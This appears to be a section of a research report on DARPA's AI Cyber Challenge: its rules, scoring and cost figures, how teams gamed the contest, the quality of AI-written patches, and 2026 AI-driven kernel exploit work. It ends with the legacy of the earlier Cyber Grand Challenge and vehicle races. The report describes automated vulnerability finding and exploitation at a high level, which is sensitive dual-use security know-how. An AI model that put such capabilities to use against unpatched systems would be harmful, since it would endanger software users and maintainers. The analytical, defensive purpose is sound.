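| Obscuring how a custom model works | Hide what the model contains or how the team trained it |
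| Pre-baking a model | Turn it into a lookup table of projects and their flaws, then submit the entries by brute force |
| Gaming the challenge code | Find planted flaws from the organisers' writing style, or by comparing the code with another copy |

Organisers can deal with some of these directly by reading suspicious patches and blocking network connections. For custom models, DARPA required teams to publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and to give the organisers access to the training data. This made a lookup table easier to detect. Nobody outside the companies that made the commercial models could inspect what those models had memorised.

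DARPA originally banned teams from comparing versions of the code under a "No Diffing" rule. The rule was dropped for the semifinal because DARPA had rewritten the projects' histories and because comparing versions is a normal method of analysis, but DARPA introduced a narrower ban for the final. Without a ban, a team doing a full scan could compare the organisers' curl with the public version and get a list of everything the organisers had changed. But a rule about what teams do can't prevent a language model that has learned curl's source code from flagging an unfamiliar function, because the model contains something like a rough copy of the code and needs no deliberate comparison.

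DARPA acknowledged that it could not rule out loopholes in the scoring, and it reserved the right to introduce new rules at any time. The ban on gaming the algorithm therefore served the same purpose as the chief judge's power to change the rules in the 2004 race. It also left teams to work out the difference between strategy and cheating. Four finalists calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover all their PoVs, and some delayed patches they were unsure of to reduce penalties. *Two-year Recap* called this side of the contest gamesmanship and a source of headaches. Still, the rules permitted it, and some of it would also help maintainers, who would rather receive one good patch than several versions of it.

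DARPA's leadership could settle disputes during a round or put them to the teams. In a vote, the organisers would post the possible courses of action, the team leaders would have 24 hours to choose, and the program manager would break a tie. DARPA wanted to avoid any appearance of bias by the organisers, but a vote would give the decision to seven teams that each knew which option would help them win.

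## What the AI Cyber Challenge results showed

DARPA announced on August 8, 2025 that the seven finalists' systems had together found 54 of the organisers' planted flaws and patched 43. Program manager Andrew Carney's slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, gave these as 77 and 61 percent of 70 known flaws. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86 and 68 percent.

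The seven missing flaws were probably in five tasks that the organisers ran but did not score, because they had supplied no harnesses for them. Carney counted 53 tasks from 28 projects, while Zhang and colleagues count 48 tasks from 24. Leaving out the five unscored tasks accounts for both differences exactly. It removes only four projects because one of the five tasks used OpenSSL, which also had a scored task.

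The 68 percent is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA described it as a share of those the systems identified. The systems patched 80 percent of the 54 flaws they found. In the 2024 semifinal, they had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, or 68 percent of those they found. Most of the improvement over the year was therefore in finding flaws. Some of it must have come from better language models and some from the final's larger budgets, longer deadlines and looser rules, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

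The number of zero-days also changed. DARPA announced 18, with 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects and report patches for 12. They don't explain the increase. The organisers were still disclosing flaws to maintainers in August 2025, and they may have later found that crashes that first looked like a single flaw were separate ones.

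More than half of the 25 flaws were in PDFBox and POI, two Java libraries for handling documents. Most entries describe crashes, exhausted memory or arithmetic errors. Only two are buffer overflows like the one in the customer-name program. The systems found real flaws that maintainers would want to fix, but few that an attacker would value highly.

### What the $152 figure counted

DARPA also announced that teams had spent about $152 per competition task. Carney instead defined the figure as the cost per success, where a success could be a PoV, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle. Total spending on cloud computing and language models was $359,000, which at $152 each gives about 2,360 successes in a contest with 63 planted flaws.

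Far fewer submissions earned points. The submission counts and accuracy rates in the study by Zhang and colleagues imply that the seven teams made about 430 accurate submissions in total: roughly 200 PoVs, 100 patches, 40 verdicts and 90 bundles. DARPA must therefore have counted many submissions that earned no points, most likely repeated PoVs for the same flaw. The system from Lacrosse, the team that finished last, generated more than 1,200 PoVs for one flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Those PoVs alone could make up half of DARPA's total.

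| What is counted | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| "Successes" implied by DARPA's figure | About 2,360 | $152 |
| Accurate submissions under the scoring rules | About 430 | About $830 |
| One team's attempt at one task (7 teams, 53 tasks) | 371 | About $970 |
| Distinct flaws found, including zero-days | 72 to 79 | About $4,500 to $5,000 |
| Distinct planted flaws found | 54 | About $6,650 |
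| Distinct planted flaws patched | 43 | About $8,350 |

DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A company pays a bounty only once for each new flaw, so the cost per distinct flaw is the fairer comparison. That cost is about 30 to 40 times higher than DARPA's figure.

That cost probably overestimates what a user would pay, because several of the seven systems often found the same flaw and a user would probably run only one. Dividing each team's spending by its accurate PoVs gives about $940 per flaw for Theori, $2,400 for Team Atlanta and $2,700 for the most expensive of the top six. These prices are still attractive, but they exclude the cost of the engineers who built the systems, and the organisers had planted nearly all of the flaws where a harness could reach them.

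Language models accounted for $82,000 of the spending, or 23 percent, and cloud computers accounted for the rest. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credits, so a shortage of credits did not hold most of them back.

### How far simple tools could get

Zhang and colleagues examined the code and technical papers of all seven systems, the organisers' records of tasks and results, and the activity logs that teams submitted during the round. They also spoke with the organisers and the finalists. Many of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, so they were partly judging their own system, though the finalists reviewed the relevant passages before the study was submitted.

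Simple tools were run on the tasks under easy conditions to test how hard the tasks were. The first, an ordinary fuzzer, ran in parallel on 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours. It was given only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, and a flaw counted as found if any of three runs triggered it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Many of the Java flaws required structured input such as XML, or made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

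The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Fifteen of these were in delta scans, which narrowed the search. Some could be reached only with compressed or specially encoded data, or with a valid PDF or spreadsheet. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of this advantage, because nearly every system included parallel fuzzing. One team, All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, added only language models to its parallel fuzzing and found several flaws that the fuzzer missed. The evidence is fairly good, although the systems had more computing power than the fuzzer and, for full scans, twice as much time.

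Seven flaws went undetected by both the fuzzer and the finalists. Two of them, in curl, required an input produced by several steps of arithmetic or encryption, and the language models kept making mistakes in the calculations. A conventional program does such calculations easily, so a system that used one for this step might have succeeded.

The two patching tools that Zhang and colleagues tried on the same flaws were agents, programs that let a language model take actions, see the results and try again. One was Claude Code, a general programming tool from Anthropic. The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received a working PoV and the crash report for every flaw. Over three runs, Claude Code correctly fixed 33 flaws and MultiRetrieval fixed 31. Together they fixed 36 different flaws.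 The model calls cost $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, or less than $8 per correct fix.

Identifying the correct fixes cost much more than running the models. For 53 flaws, Claude Code produced a patch that passed the automatic checks, but two human reviewers found that 20 of these repairs, or 38 percent, were wrong. For MultiRetrieval, they found that 26 of 57, or 46 percent, were wrong. These appear to be counts of flaws rather than individual patches, since Claude Code's 33 correct repairs and 20 wrong ones add up to 53. The review took two person-weeks, which would cost about $7,700 at $200,000 a year, more than 20 times the bill for the models.

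Some of the wrong patches would be hard to spot without knowing the software. When a program got stuck in an infinite loop, the agents often put an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch to an archive library rewrote links between files during extraction, when it should only have checked where the links led.

Some of the 43 flaws the contest counted as patched therefore probably have repairs that a maintainer would reject. Zhang and colleagues write that most finalists' systems produced wrong patches at lower rates than the two agents, and cite patch accuracy of 84 percent for Team Atlanta and 79 percent for Trail of Bits. But those rates come from the contest's scoring, which relied mainly on automatic checks and pooled PoVs, while human reviewers judged the agents' patches.

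### Why Team Atlanta won

The table gives the final scores, penalties and spending that Zhang and colleagues reported. The numbers of accurate PoVs and patches are calculated from their accuracy rates.

| Team | Final score | Accurate PoVs | Accurate patches | Points lost to inaccuracy | Computing and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | 0.4 | $103,300 |
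| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | 0.6 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | 0.1 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1.1 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 percent more than Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running. The scored round lasted 143 hours, and the organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but the logs show no activity from Trail of Bits after the third phase or from Theori after the fourth. Team Atlanta built most of its lead from the third phase onward. Ordinary fuzzing could find many of the flaws in that part of the round, so scoring on them mainly required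 a working system.

The Java scores are a better guide to technical ability, because the organisers released all but one of the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Team Atlanta led Theori by 15 percent on Java tasks, with 122.1 points to 106.3, compared with 86 percent overall. Trail of Bits scored 63.8. Theori also earned the most points for finding Java flaws. But Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for all the tasks based on POI, which contained 7 of the 23 Java flaws. Theori may well have been close to Team Atlanta in ability, and was probably ahead of Trail of Bits.

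Theori lost second place because of the accuracy penalty. Before penalties, it had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, which cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money. The category scores in Carney's slides are slightly higher than those in Zhang and colleagues' study because the slides list them before the penalty and the study lists them after it.

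The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved more flaws than any team except the winner but finished sixth because of the bug in its patch submission system. Other failures were more mundane. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up 455 megabytes each when built, and they filled the disks or memory of some systems. One flaw in systemd, a program that manages Linux computers, crashed the software only on the second run. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times, so systems that tested theirs only once threw away a correct answer. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes for patching each flaw, and building Wireshark used up most of that time.

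These examples support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The ranking measured how well a complete system found flaws, patched them and kept working for six days while nobody could repair it. That is useful to a company that wants to leave such a system running unattended, but much less useful to a researcher who wants to know which methods work best, because a full disk and a weak method both produce a missing score. Each system also had only one scored run, so a different bug could have changed the order. For the same reasons, a low score is poor evidence that a team's language models could not find or exploit a flaw.

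The logs are not enough to fully explain why a particular system succeeded or failed, because teams chose which records to upload and each system combined several methods on the same task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers of future contests plan the logging for later analysis and enter baseline systems of their own. Both would cost little compared with the rest of the contest. Running a plain fuzzer and a simple patching agent alongside the teams would have shown during the contest how much of each score came from more advanced methods.

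### Finding and patching flaws in late 2026

The models the finalists used most, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, were current in mid-2025. Newer models are far better at turning flaws into attacks. In 2026 Anthropic had two of its models try to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another 29 cases, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which is close to what counted as a successful attack in the CGC final.

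OpenAI worked on a much larger target, the Linux kernel, which the AIxCC organisers had dropped after the semifinal. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes an automated pipeline in which AI agents look for flaws, confirm them, check whether an attacker could exploit them and write patches. In one run, it confirmed and generated patches for 948 flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. The model calls cost $1.2 million.

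Kovacs (2026) reported in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the agents built a working exploit for each of the 948 flaws, using a model that OpenAI had not released. The pipeline reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in isolated environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, so about 630 were not under public discussion.

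OpenAI spent about $1,280 per flaw, which was within the range of the top six AIxCC systems, but its agents did something much harder. They had to gain full control of the operating system, while an AIxCC system only had to crash a program through a harness that someone had already written. OpenAI also spent a little over three times as much as the seven finalists combined and found about 38 times as many real flaws. The 38-fold difference somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the AIxCC systems had at most 12 hours per task and devoted much of their effort to planted flaws.

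The AIxCC finalists' systems missed 14 percent of the planted flaws. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for OpenAI's agents, because the total number of exploitable flaws in the kernel is unknown.

Patching has improved less clearly. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six flaws made public between March and May 2026. They chose flaws whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. Both models graded each patch, and the results use the average.

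1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) found that 26 percent of 6,080 LLM-written patches fixed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20 percent fixed it but changed how the software behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 54 percent left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both. These figures exclude 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

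These rates are not directly comparable with the 38 and 46 percent for the AIxCC baselines, which cover only patches that had passed automatic checks. The 1Password test was also harsh, because some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the flaw and the models ran at default settings. But even when all the guidance was correct, the share of clean fixes rose only to 31 percent. 1Password acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and stronger models have come out since. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a patch is correct just because a model can write one for about $2 or $3.

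Maintainers now receive far more reports than they did during AIxCC. For several years, each release of the Linux kernel fixed about 500 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and TechSpot (2026) reported that AI discoveries had raised the number to nearly 2,000. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a program to help open-source projects, engineers from Trail of Bits worked full time with OpenAI's models on 19 projects. By the time OpenAI published its first results, they had identified hundreds of security issues but merged only dozens of patches. If one in ten of OpenAI's 948 kernel patches has a hidden defect, reviewers will have to catch about 95 bad patches.

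## What remains of the vehicle races and the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA spent roughly $47 million on the three vehicle races and $57 million on the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC). The races produced engineers who later built driverless cars, but left no course where anyone could test one. The CGC left nearly everything needed to hold it again, and researchers were still using its programs in 2025, though only a small minority of studies in the field relied on them.

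### Courses, papers and recordings from the races

DARPA built almost nothing permanent for the races. The desert routes crossed public land, and the 2007 course used the streets of a closed air base. DARPA reused some equipment from one race to the next, but it never held a fourth race for driverless cars. Its ten-year review described military vehicles and new competitions that followed from the races, but mentioned no course, radio or tracking equipment still in use. A team that built a better car in 2008 had no way to get a score comparable with Boss's.

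Companies built private test sites instead. Google leased part of Castle, another former air base in California, and staged difficult traffic situations there to test its own cars.

The written record lasted better. The *Journal of Field Robotics* published special issues on the 2005 and 2007 races, in which leading teams described their sensors and software in detail. In 2010 members of MIT's team released recordings of 90 kilometres of driving by their car, Talos, made with five cameras and 13 laser scanners. The recordings include both of the collisions between robots in the Urban Challenge. They are useful for testing whether a program can recognise the car ahead, but not how well it drives, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to its decisions.

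KITTI, a set of recordings and tests published in 2012, became widely used. Researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago made it with a car from the AnnieWAY project, whose earlier vehicle had been eliminated from the 2007 final. Its online service scores how accurately programs detect objects or estimate distances. KITTI is probably the closest thing to a public testbed that came out of the races, though it tests perception rather than driving.

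### Whether the races created the driverless car industry

The best evidence that the races created the industry is the later careers of their entrants. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, little more than a year after the Urban Challenge, under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team. Google also hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's team, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a riderless motorcycle in the desert races. The project became Waymo, which runs commercial robotaxis. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, a self-driving truck company, and Dave Ferguson, also from the Carnegie Mellon team, co-founded Nuro.

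David Hall, who ran a loudspeaker company called Velodyne, competed in the desert races and then designed a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that measured distances all around a car. Five of the six cars that finished the Urban Challenge carried one, and many companies' early test cars used Velodyne sensors.

Cars had steered themselves on public roads long before DARPA's first vehicle race in 2004. In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a minivan whose computer steered for 98 percent of the 2,849 miles while they worked the accelerator and brake. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns's group had a car that also controlled its own speed and could overtake on the motorway. DARPA had helped pay for the Navlab project through ordinary contracts since the 1980s, so Carnegie Mellon entered the races with about 20 years of experience.

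Private companies also spent far more than DARPA. General Motors put over $10 billion into its robotaxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in 2024. That is more than 200 times the cost of all three races. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single funding round the same year. Work on that scale cannot be credited to the races, although investors might have waited longer without them.

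The races most likely sped up the development of the self-driving industry by showing that the problem was solvable and by bringing together the people who could solve it. Nobody knows by how many years, and DARPA acknowledged that the effects are hard to quantify. The military result is easier to judge. DARPA wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers on dangerous work such as supply convoys, and Oshkosh did develop an unmanned TerraMax for the Marine Corps. But the armed forces came nowhere near Congress's goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

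No public test of driverless car safety seems to derive from the races. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A 2020 United Nations regulation requires track tests for automated lane keeping, but it grew out of the existing system for approving new cars. DARPA's judging would have been hard to adopt anyway, because the agency never published its penalties.

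### The archive at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

DARPA planned for the CGC to leave more behind. Its program page lists a lasting research community and a public, high-fidelity recording of the contest among the expected benefits.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* describes a collection of 250 programs. Each comes with the tests and PoVs that its authors wrote for the contest, so a researcher can check a patch as the organisers did. The archive also has the patched programs and PoVs that teams submitted in both events. For the final, it includes the filters that machines used to block suspicious network traffic and step-by-step records of what the successful attacks did inside the target program.

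The scoring infrastructure also survives. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Infrastructure and Tools* offers virtual machines (software copies of a complete computer) for each event, the source code of the organisers' tools, and the software that turned rounds of the final into videos. The laboratory makes them free for research or for hosting a similar event. A newcomer can reconstruct the test but has to supply the computers and staff.

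Not everyone knew the data had been published. In April 2017, eight months after the final, Dan Guido of Trail of Bits wrote on a security mailing list that DARPA had not released the raw data. Manouchehri (2017) replied that it had been out for a few months and contained about 20,000 replacement programs. People who found the data still had to work out what it meant. fuzyll unpacked 37 gigabytes of files, inferred which number stood for which team, and could not find a full explanation of the final's scoring formula. A browsable version, which Nighswander (2017) announced on the list on April 24, made the material much easier to use.

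### Running the programs without DECREE

Anyone who wanted to run the contest programs in their original form first had to install DECREE. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate, this meant installing two programs that manage virtual machines, downloading a configuration file, and then downloading and starting DECREE. Most security tools would not work on DECREE because it used its own program format and system calls.

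Trail of Bits removed this obstacle in 2016 by adapting the programs to Windows, Mac OS X and Linux. Two interns did most of the work. They left most of the programs' code unchanged and wrote a small library that translated each of DECREE's seven system calls into its equivalent on these systems. They also made minor changes so the programs would build with different compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs.

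Trail of Bits hoped that the programs would become an industry standard, as shared tests had in machine learning. A buyer could then compare tools by the number of flaws they found, the time they took or the kinds of flaws they missed. The collection could also show how much a defensive technique slowed a program down and how the technique compared with a real patch.

The port made further adaptations easier. GrammaTech, which had been part of the runner-up team, TECHx, reused some of it in a version that also runs on ARM processors, the type found in most phones. But the port also needed maintenance, because it builds 32-bit programs by default and later versions of Apple's operating system do not support them without extra steps.

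### The contest format after the final

The human contest at DEF CON in 2016 used the CGC format so that Mayhem could take part. Human teams normally control their own servers in such contests, but the organizer, Legitimate Business Syndicate, had them submit everything through the interface the machines had used. Teams could also adopt a rival's patch as their own.

Even with DARPA's software and documentation available, the organisers made a scoring error. They had told some teams that the system would run each attack again in later rounds, but it did not, so they had to rerun the game after the conference to correct the scores. They then promised to release the game's source code and data and predicted that technology derived from the CGC would become a regular part of hacking contests.

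DEF CON stopped using the CGC format in 2017, when the same organisers switched to cLEMENCy, a computer architecture they had invented. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *cLEMENCy* (2017) explains that one member had wanted a custom architecture for the group's final year ever since joining in January 2014, so the CGC's failings were not the reason for the change.

China's government has used DARPA's idea of a contest between machines more regularly than DARPA has. In *Robot Hacking Games*, Cary (2021) attributes China's interest in such contests to the CGC and describes a series of government-backed competitions in finding, exploiting and patching flaws automatically. Schneier (2022) counted at least seven since 2017, many with several qualifying rounds, and called it inexplicable that DARPA had never repeated its own event. DARPA returned to the subject the following year with AIxCC, but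 the systems did not attack one another. China's adoption of the idea shows a real drawback of publicising a contest in a skill that attackers can also use.

### How researchers used the programs

The CGC programs became a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing tools, but never the standard one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found that researchers had used the programs to evaluate four fuzzers in the previous two years. Of the 296 programs it counted, researchers had tested Driller on 126, VUzzer on 63 and Steelix on 17. Results on such different subsets can't be compared, so the programs lost much of their value as a shared benchmark.

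*Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger count of benchmarks, based on a random sample of 150 of the 289 fuzzing papers that leading conferences published between 2018 and 2023. The table shows the five most common benchmarks, and a paper could use more than one.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Papers using it |
|---|---|---|
| LAVA-M | Four small utilities with automatically inserted flaws | 26 (17%) |
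| FuzzBench | Real programs, scored mainly by how much code a fuzzer reaches | 15 (10%) |
| Google Fuzzer Test Suite | Real programs with known flaws | 12 (8%) |
| CGC | Programs written for the contest | 8 (5%) |
| Magma | Real programs with past flaws put back | 6 (4%) |
| None | | 91 (61%) |

If the sample is representative, about 15 of the 289 papers used the CGC programs. That is few for a collection that cost DARPA so much, although most fuzzing researchers used no standard benchmark at all. The count also excludes papers that were not mainly about fuzzing, such as those on automatic patching, for which the collection was unusually well suited.

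A few researchers still used the CGC programs. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) compared four collections and chose the CGC programs because their flaws were diverse and similar to those in real software. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) used the CGC programs as a second benchmark alongside Magma, but acknowledged that they were less realistic.

### Why critics found the programs unrepresentative

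The main objection to testing fuzzers on the CGC programs was that the programs were small. Klees and colleagues reported that those from the qualifying event averaged only 1,774 lines of code, and that many communicated through simple typed commands. The smallest project in the AIxCC final had about 16,000 lines. A fuzzer that can explore a small program thoroughly may not be able to do the same with a large one, so a good score on the CGC programs may not carry over to larger software. Klees and colleagues knew of no independent study that had checked whether it did.

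Another objection was that people had written the flaws on purpose. In 2024, Schloegel and colleagues described the collection as "widely considered outdated and inadequate" and grouped it with LAVA-M as a benchmark with artificial flaws, which are often shallow and easy for fuzzers to find. This criticism fits LAVA-M better, because its flaws follow a simple pattern that basic techniques can exploit. People wrote the CGC's flaws by hand, and the seven finalists managed to attack only 20 of 82 programs. Crashing a program is easier than attacking it, but even in the qualifying event, all 28 machines together failed to crash roughly a quarter of the programs.

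In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found that the CGC's programs were varied and covered more types of flaw than their own benchmark, Magma. They criticized the programs for not resembling real software in size or complexity.

The programs' source code and answers have been public for about a decade, so a language model may simply have memorized the flaws, a problem that early critics did not need to consider. Trail of Bits had feared the same problem in AIxCC.

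### What replaced them

Magma combines real software with a list of known flaws. Its developers take a flaw that a project has already fixed and put it back into a recent version. They also add a check that records whether a test input reached the faulty line and whether it met the conditions for the flaw to cause harm. In the customer-name program, a short name would reach the flaw and a 40-character name would trigger it. When a fuzzer misses a flaw, the check shows whether it never reached the faulty line or reached it but didn't produce an input that triggers the flaw.

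The original version of Magma had 118 flaws in seven projects totaling 2 million lines of code. Hazimeh and colleagues counted at least 45 papers that had used Magma since 2021, including 14 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. It is therefore now more widely used than the CGC programs, although the count comes from Magma's own developers.

But real software keeps changing, and by 2025, 57 of the 138 flaws in the previous version of Magma (41 percent) no longer fitted the current code. The developers repaired most of them, retired 11 and released a version with 127 flaws. In a 24-hour test, three common fuzzers together triggered only 43, so the benchmark still had plenty of room to distinguish better tools.

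The CGC programs avoid this work because nobody else is changing them, but they resemble current software less every year. Klees and colleagues had proposed avoiding both problems by combining a fixed collection with regular competitions on new, secret programs, which would then be added to the collection. DARPA had built everything needed for the first round of such a series but never ran a second round.

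### Mayhem and the other finalists' tools

Mayhem predated the CGC, much as Navlab predated the desert races. Carnegie Mellon researchers described an early version in 2012, the year some of them founded ForAllSecure. In one study, Brumley and colleagues ran it on 37,391 programs for the Debian version of Linux and found 13,875 new bugs, at an average computing cost of 28 cents per bug.

The contest changed the technology. Brumley had considered symbolic execution the more promising method, but 67 percent of the bugs Mayhem found in the contest came from fuzzing. Often symbolic execution put the program being tested into an unusual state, and a fuzzer then found the flaw. Brumley concluded that several methods working together would always beat a single one.

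ForAllSecure then spent more than three years testing prototypes with military users, including Air Force cyber units and the Navy's ship and weapons command. In April 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded the company a five-year, $45 million contract, C4ISRNET (2020) reported. That was more than 20 times its 2016 prize. The Defense Innovation Unit's product listing describes Mayhem as a tool for Linux-based systems that finds unknown flaws by fuzzing and generates security tests. The listing has much less about automatic program repair, which was half of the original contest.

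The company launched its first commercial product in 2019 and later renamed itself Mayhem Security. In November 2025 it was bought by Bugcrowd, which pays outside hackers to find flaws in its customers' software. Mayhem Security then had 11 employees, according to CRN, and had raised $36 million from investors, according to SecurityWeek. Bugcrowd did not disclose the price, but it told SecurityWeek that the purchase had nearly doubled its own valuation, previously reported at over $1 billion. That increase seems surprising given Mayhem Security's small size.

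Bugcrowd (2025) announced that Mayhem Security, the winner of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, had also begun selling training environments to developers of language models. These environments are close to testbeds, and a model learns in them by trying to run, break and repair real software.

Other finalists shared their work more openly. Shellphish published Mechanical Phish's source code after the final and kept developing angr, the free program-analysis toolkit on which the system was built. Researchers still use angr. Shellphish was the only CGC finalist to reach the AIxCC final under the same name. Trail of Bits, which had missed the CGC final, came second in the AIxCC final. The research community DARPA had hoped for outlasted the contest, though few of its members still used DECREE.

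## What remains of the AI Cyber Challenge

All seven finalists published their cyber reasoning systems in August 2025, the month DARPA announced the winners. Anyone who accepted prize money had to release their software as open source, according to *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast by the Open Source Security Foundation, which advised the organisers. By the following spring, however, few people outside the teams could run the systems, and the organisers had not yet released all the data needed to repeat the test.

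### What the organisers published

Carney presented a release schedule at the award ceremony. The table compares it with what happened.

| Material | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CRSs from Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits | August 8, 2025 | Released that day |
| SHERPA, a tool that writes harnesses | August 8, 2025 | Released that day |
| CRSs from All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse | August 10 and 24, 2025 | Released, apparently in August |
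| Competition API and scoring software | October 2025 | Released, date unclear |
| Complete challenges and results database | October 2025 | Still unreleased in February 2026 |
| CRUMBS, a benchmark for AI models | No separate date | Listed as "coming soon" |

AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* offers the competition API, the software that computed the final scores, and an interactive viewer for the challenge code. Judging by its name, CRUMBS (Cyber Reasoning Unified Model Benchmark System) would test language models rather than complete cyber reasoning systems. The organisers explain in AIxCC's *Data Explorer* that they can't release its data until they have finished processing disclosures, which are reports of real flaws to the software's maintainers.

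Attackers could use the logs to learn how to exploit unpatched software, which is a good reason to hold back some of the data. But the zero-days that Zhang and colleagues list were in only 10 of the 24 projects, so the organisers could probably have released the challenges for the other 14 much earlier. After the CGC, DARPA published the raw data within months.

Most of the visible reuse comes from the finalists. The team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain maintains a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by how well they find and patch the contest's flaws. Team Atlanta has built a benchmark, CRSBench, from AIxCC challenges and its internal tests.

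A student contest, CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge* (2026), has also adopted the format. Teams of up to four build a CRS that has to find and patch flaws in C and C++ programs without help. The organisers use Team Atlanta's evaluation software and give every team two working systems to start from, built on the programming agents Codex and Claude Code. They also collect the agents' logs and rerun the submitted systems to check the results. Team Atlanta provides the top prize of $600. There is little sign that anyone has used DARPA's own API or scoring software to run another contest.

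### Why outsiders couldn't run the systems

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) reported that all seven finalists' systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". Most of these researchers work at Georgia Tech and several belonged to Team Atlanta, so they had an interest in promoting the remedy they had built. But they examined the published code of all seven systems, and the faults they described included those of their own winning system, Atlantis.

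Every team had built the same supporting services for itself, which was part of the problem. Each CRS needed software to divide work among many computers, limit spending on language models, and rebuild a project after every attempted patch. Five teams used the same open-source program, LiteLLM, to send requests to different AI companies, but each wrote its own budget controls around it. When an AI company or cloud provider changes its interface, each team has to make much the same repair to its own code.

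DARPA had partly caused this duplication by giving the finalists more freedom. In the semifinal, the systems ran in a tightly restricted environment that the organisers provided. For the final, each team set up its own system on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This allowed more ambitious designs but left seven sets of supporting software to maintain.

The systems also depended on a cloud environment that closed after the contest. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage (about 46,000 gigabytes), and it added computers from Azure as it ran. Anyone else running the published code would have to supply their own computers. Taesoo Kim, the Georgia Tech professor who led Team Atlanta, told OpenSSF that even the team no longer had such resources.

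The systems were still hard to take apart. If a researcher thinks Atlantis has the best fuzzer and Buttercup, the system from Trail of Bits, writes the best patches, combining them would mean rewriting one system's component inside the other. The same problem prevents a fair test of either part, because replacing only Buttercup's fuzzer would mean rewriting much of the system.

Describing all seven systems as "largely unusable" was somewhat too strong. Three teams had released standalone versions, and Shellphish had published a guide to running its system locally. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* describes a version that runs on an ordinary laptop with 8 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory and finds and patches a sample flaw in less than ten minutes. The company maintains this version but not the ones it entered in the contest. When Chin and colleagues presented their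 work at a conference in August 2026, they changed "all seven" to "the majority".

In a 2026 talk to open-source developers, Chin said the published systems were largely unmaintained, and classed two as archived, three as inactive and two as active. This neglect is unsurprising, because a contest rewards a system for working during one particular week. Kim said Team Atlanta had put off even academic publications to concentrate on winning.

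### A shared framework for the systems

As a remedy, Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a framework that supplies the common services so that a CRS only has to contain its methods for finding or repairing flaws. It works with projects in the OSS-Fuzz format.

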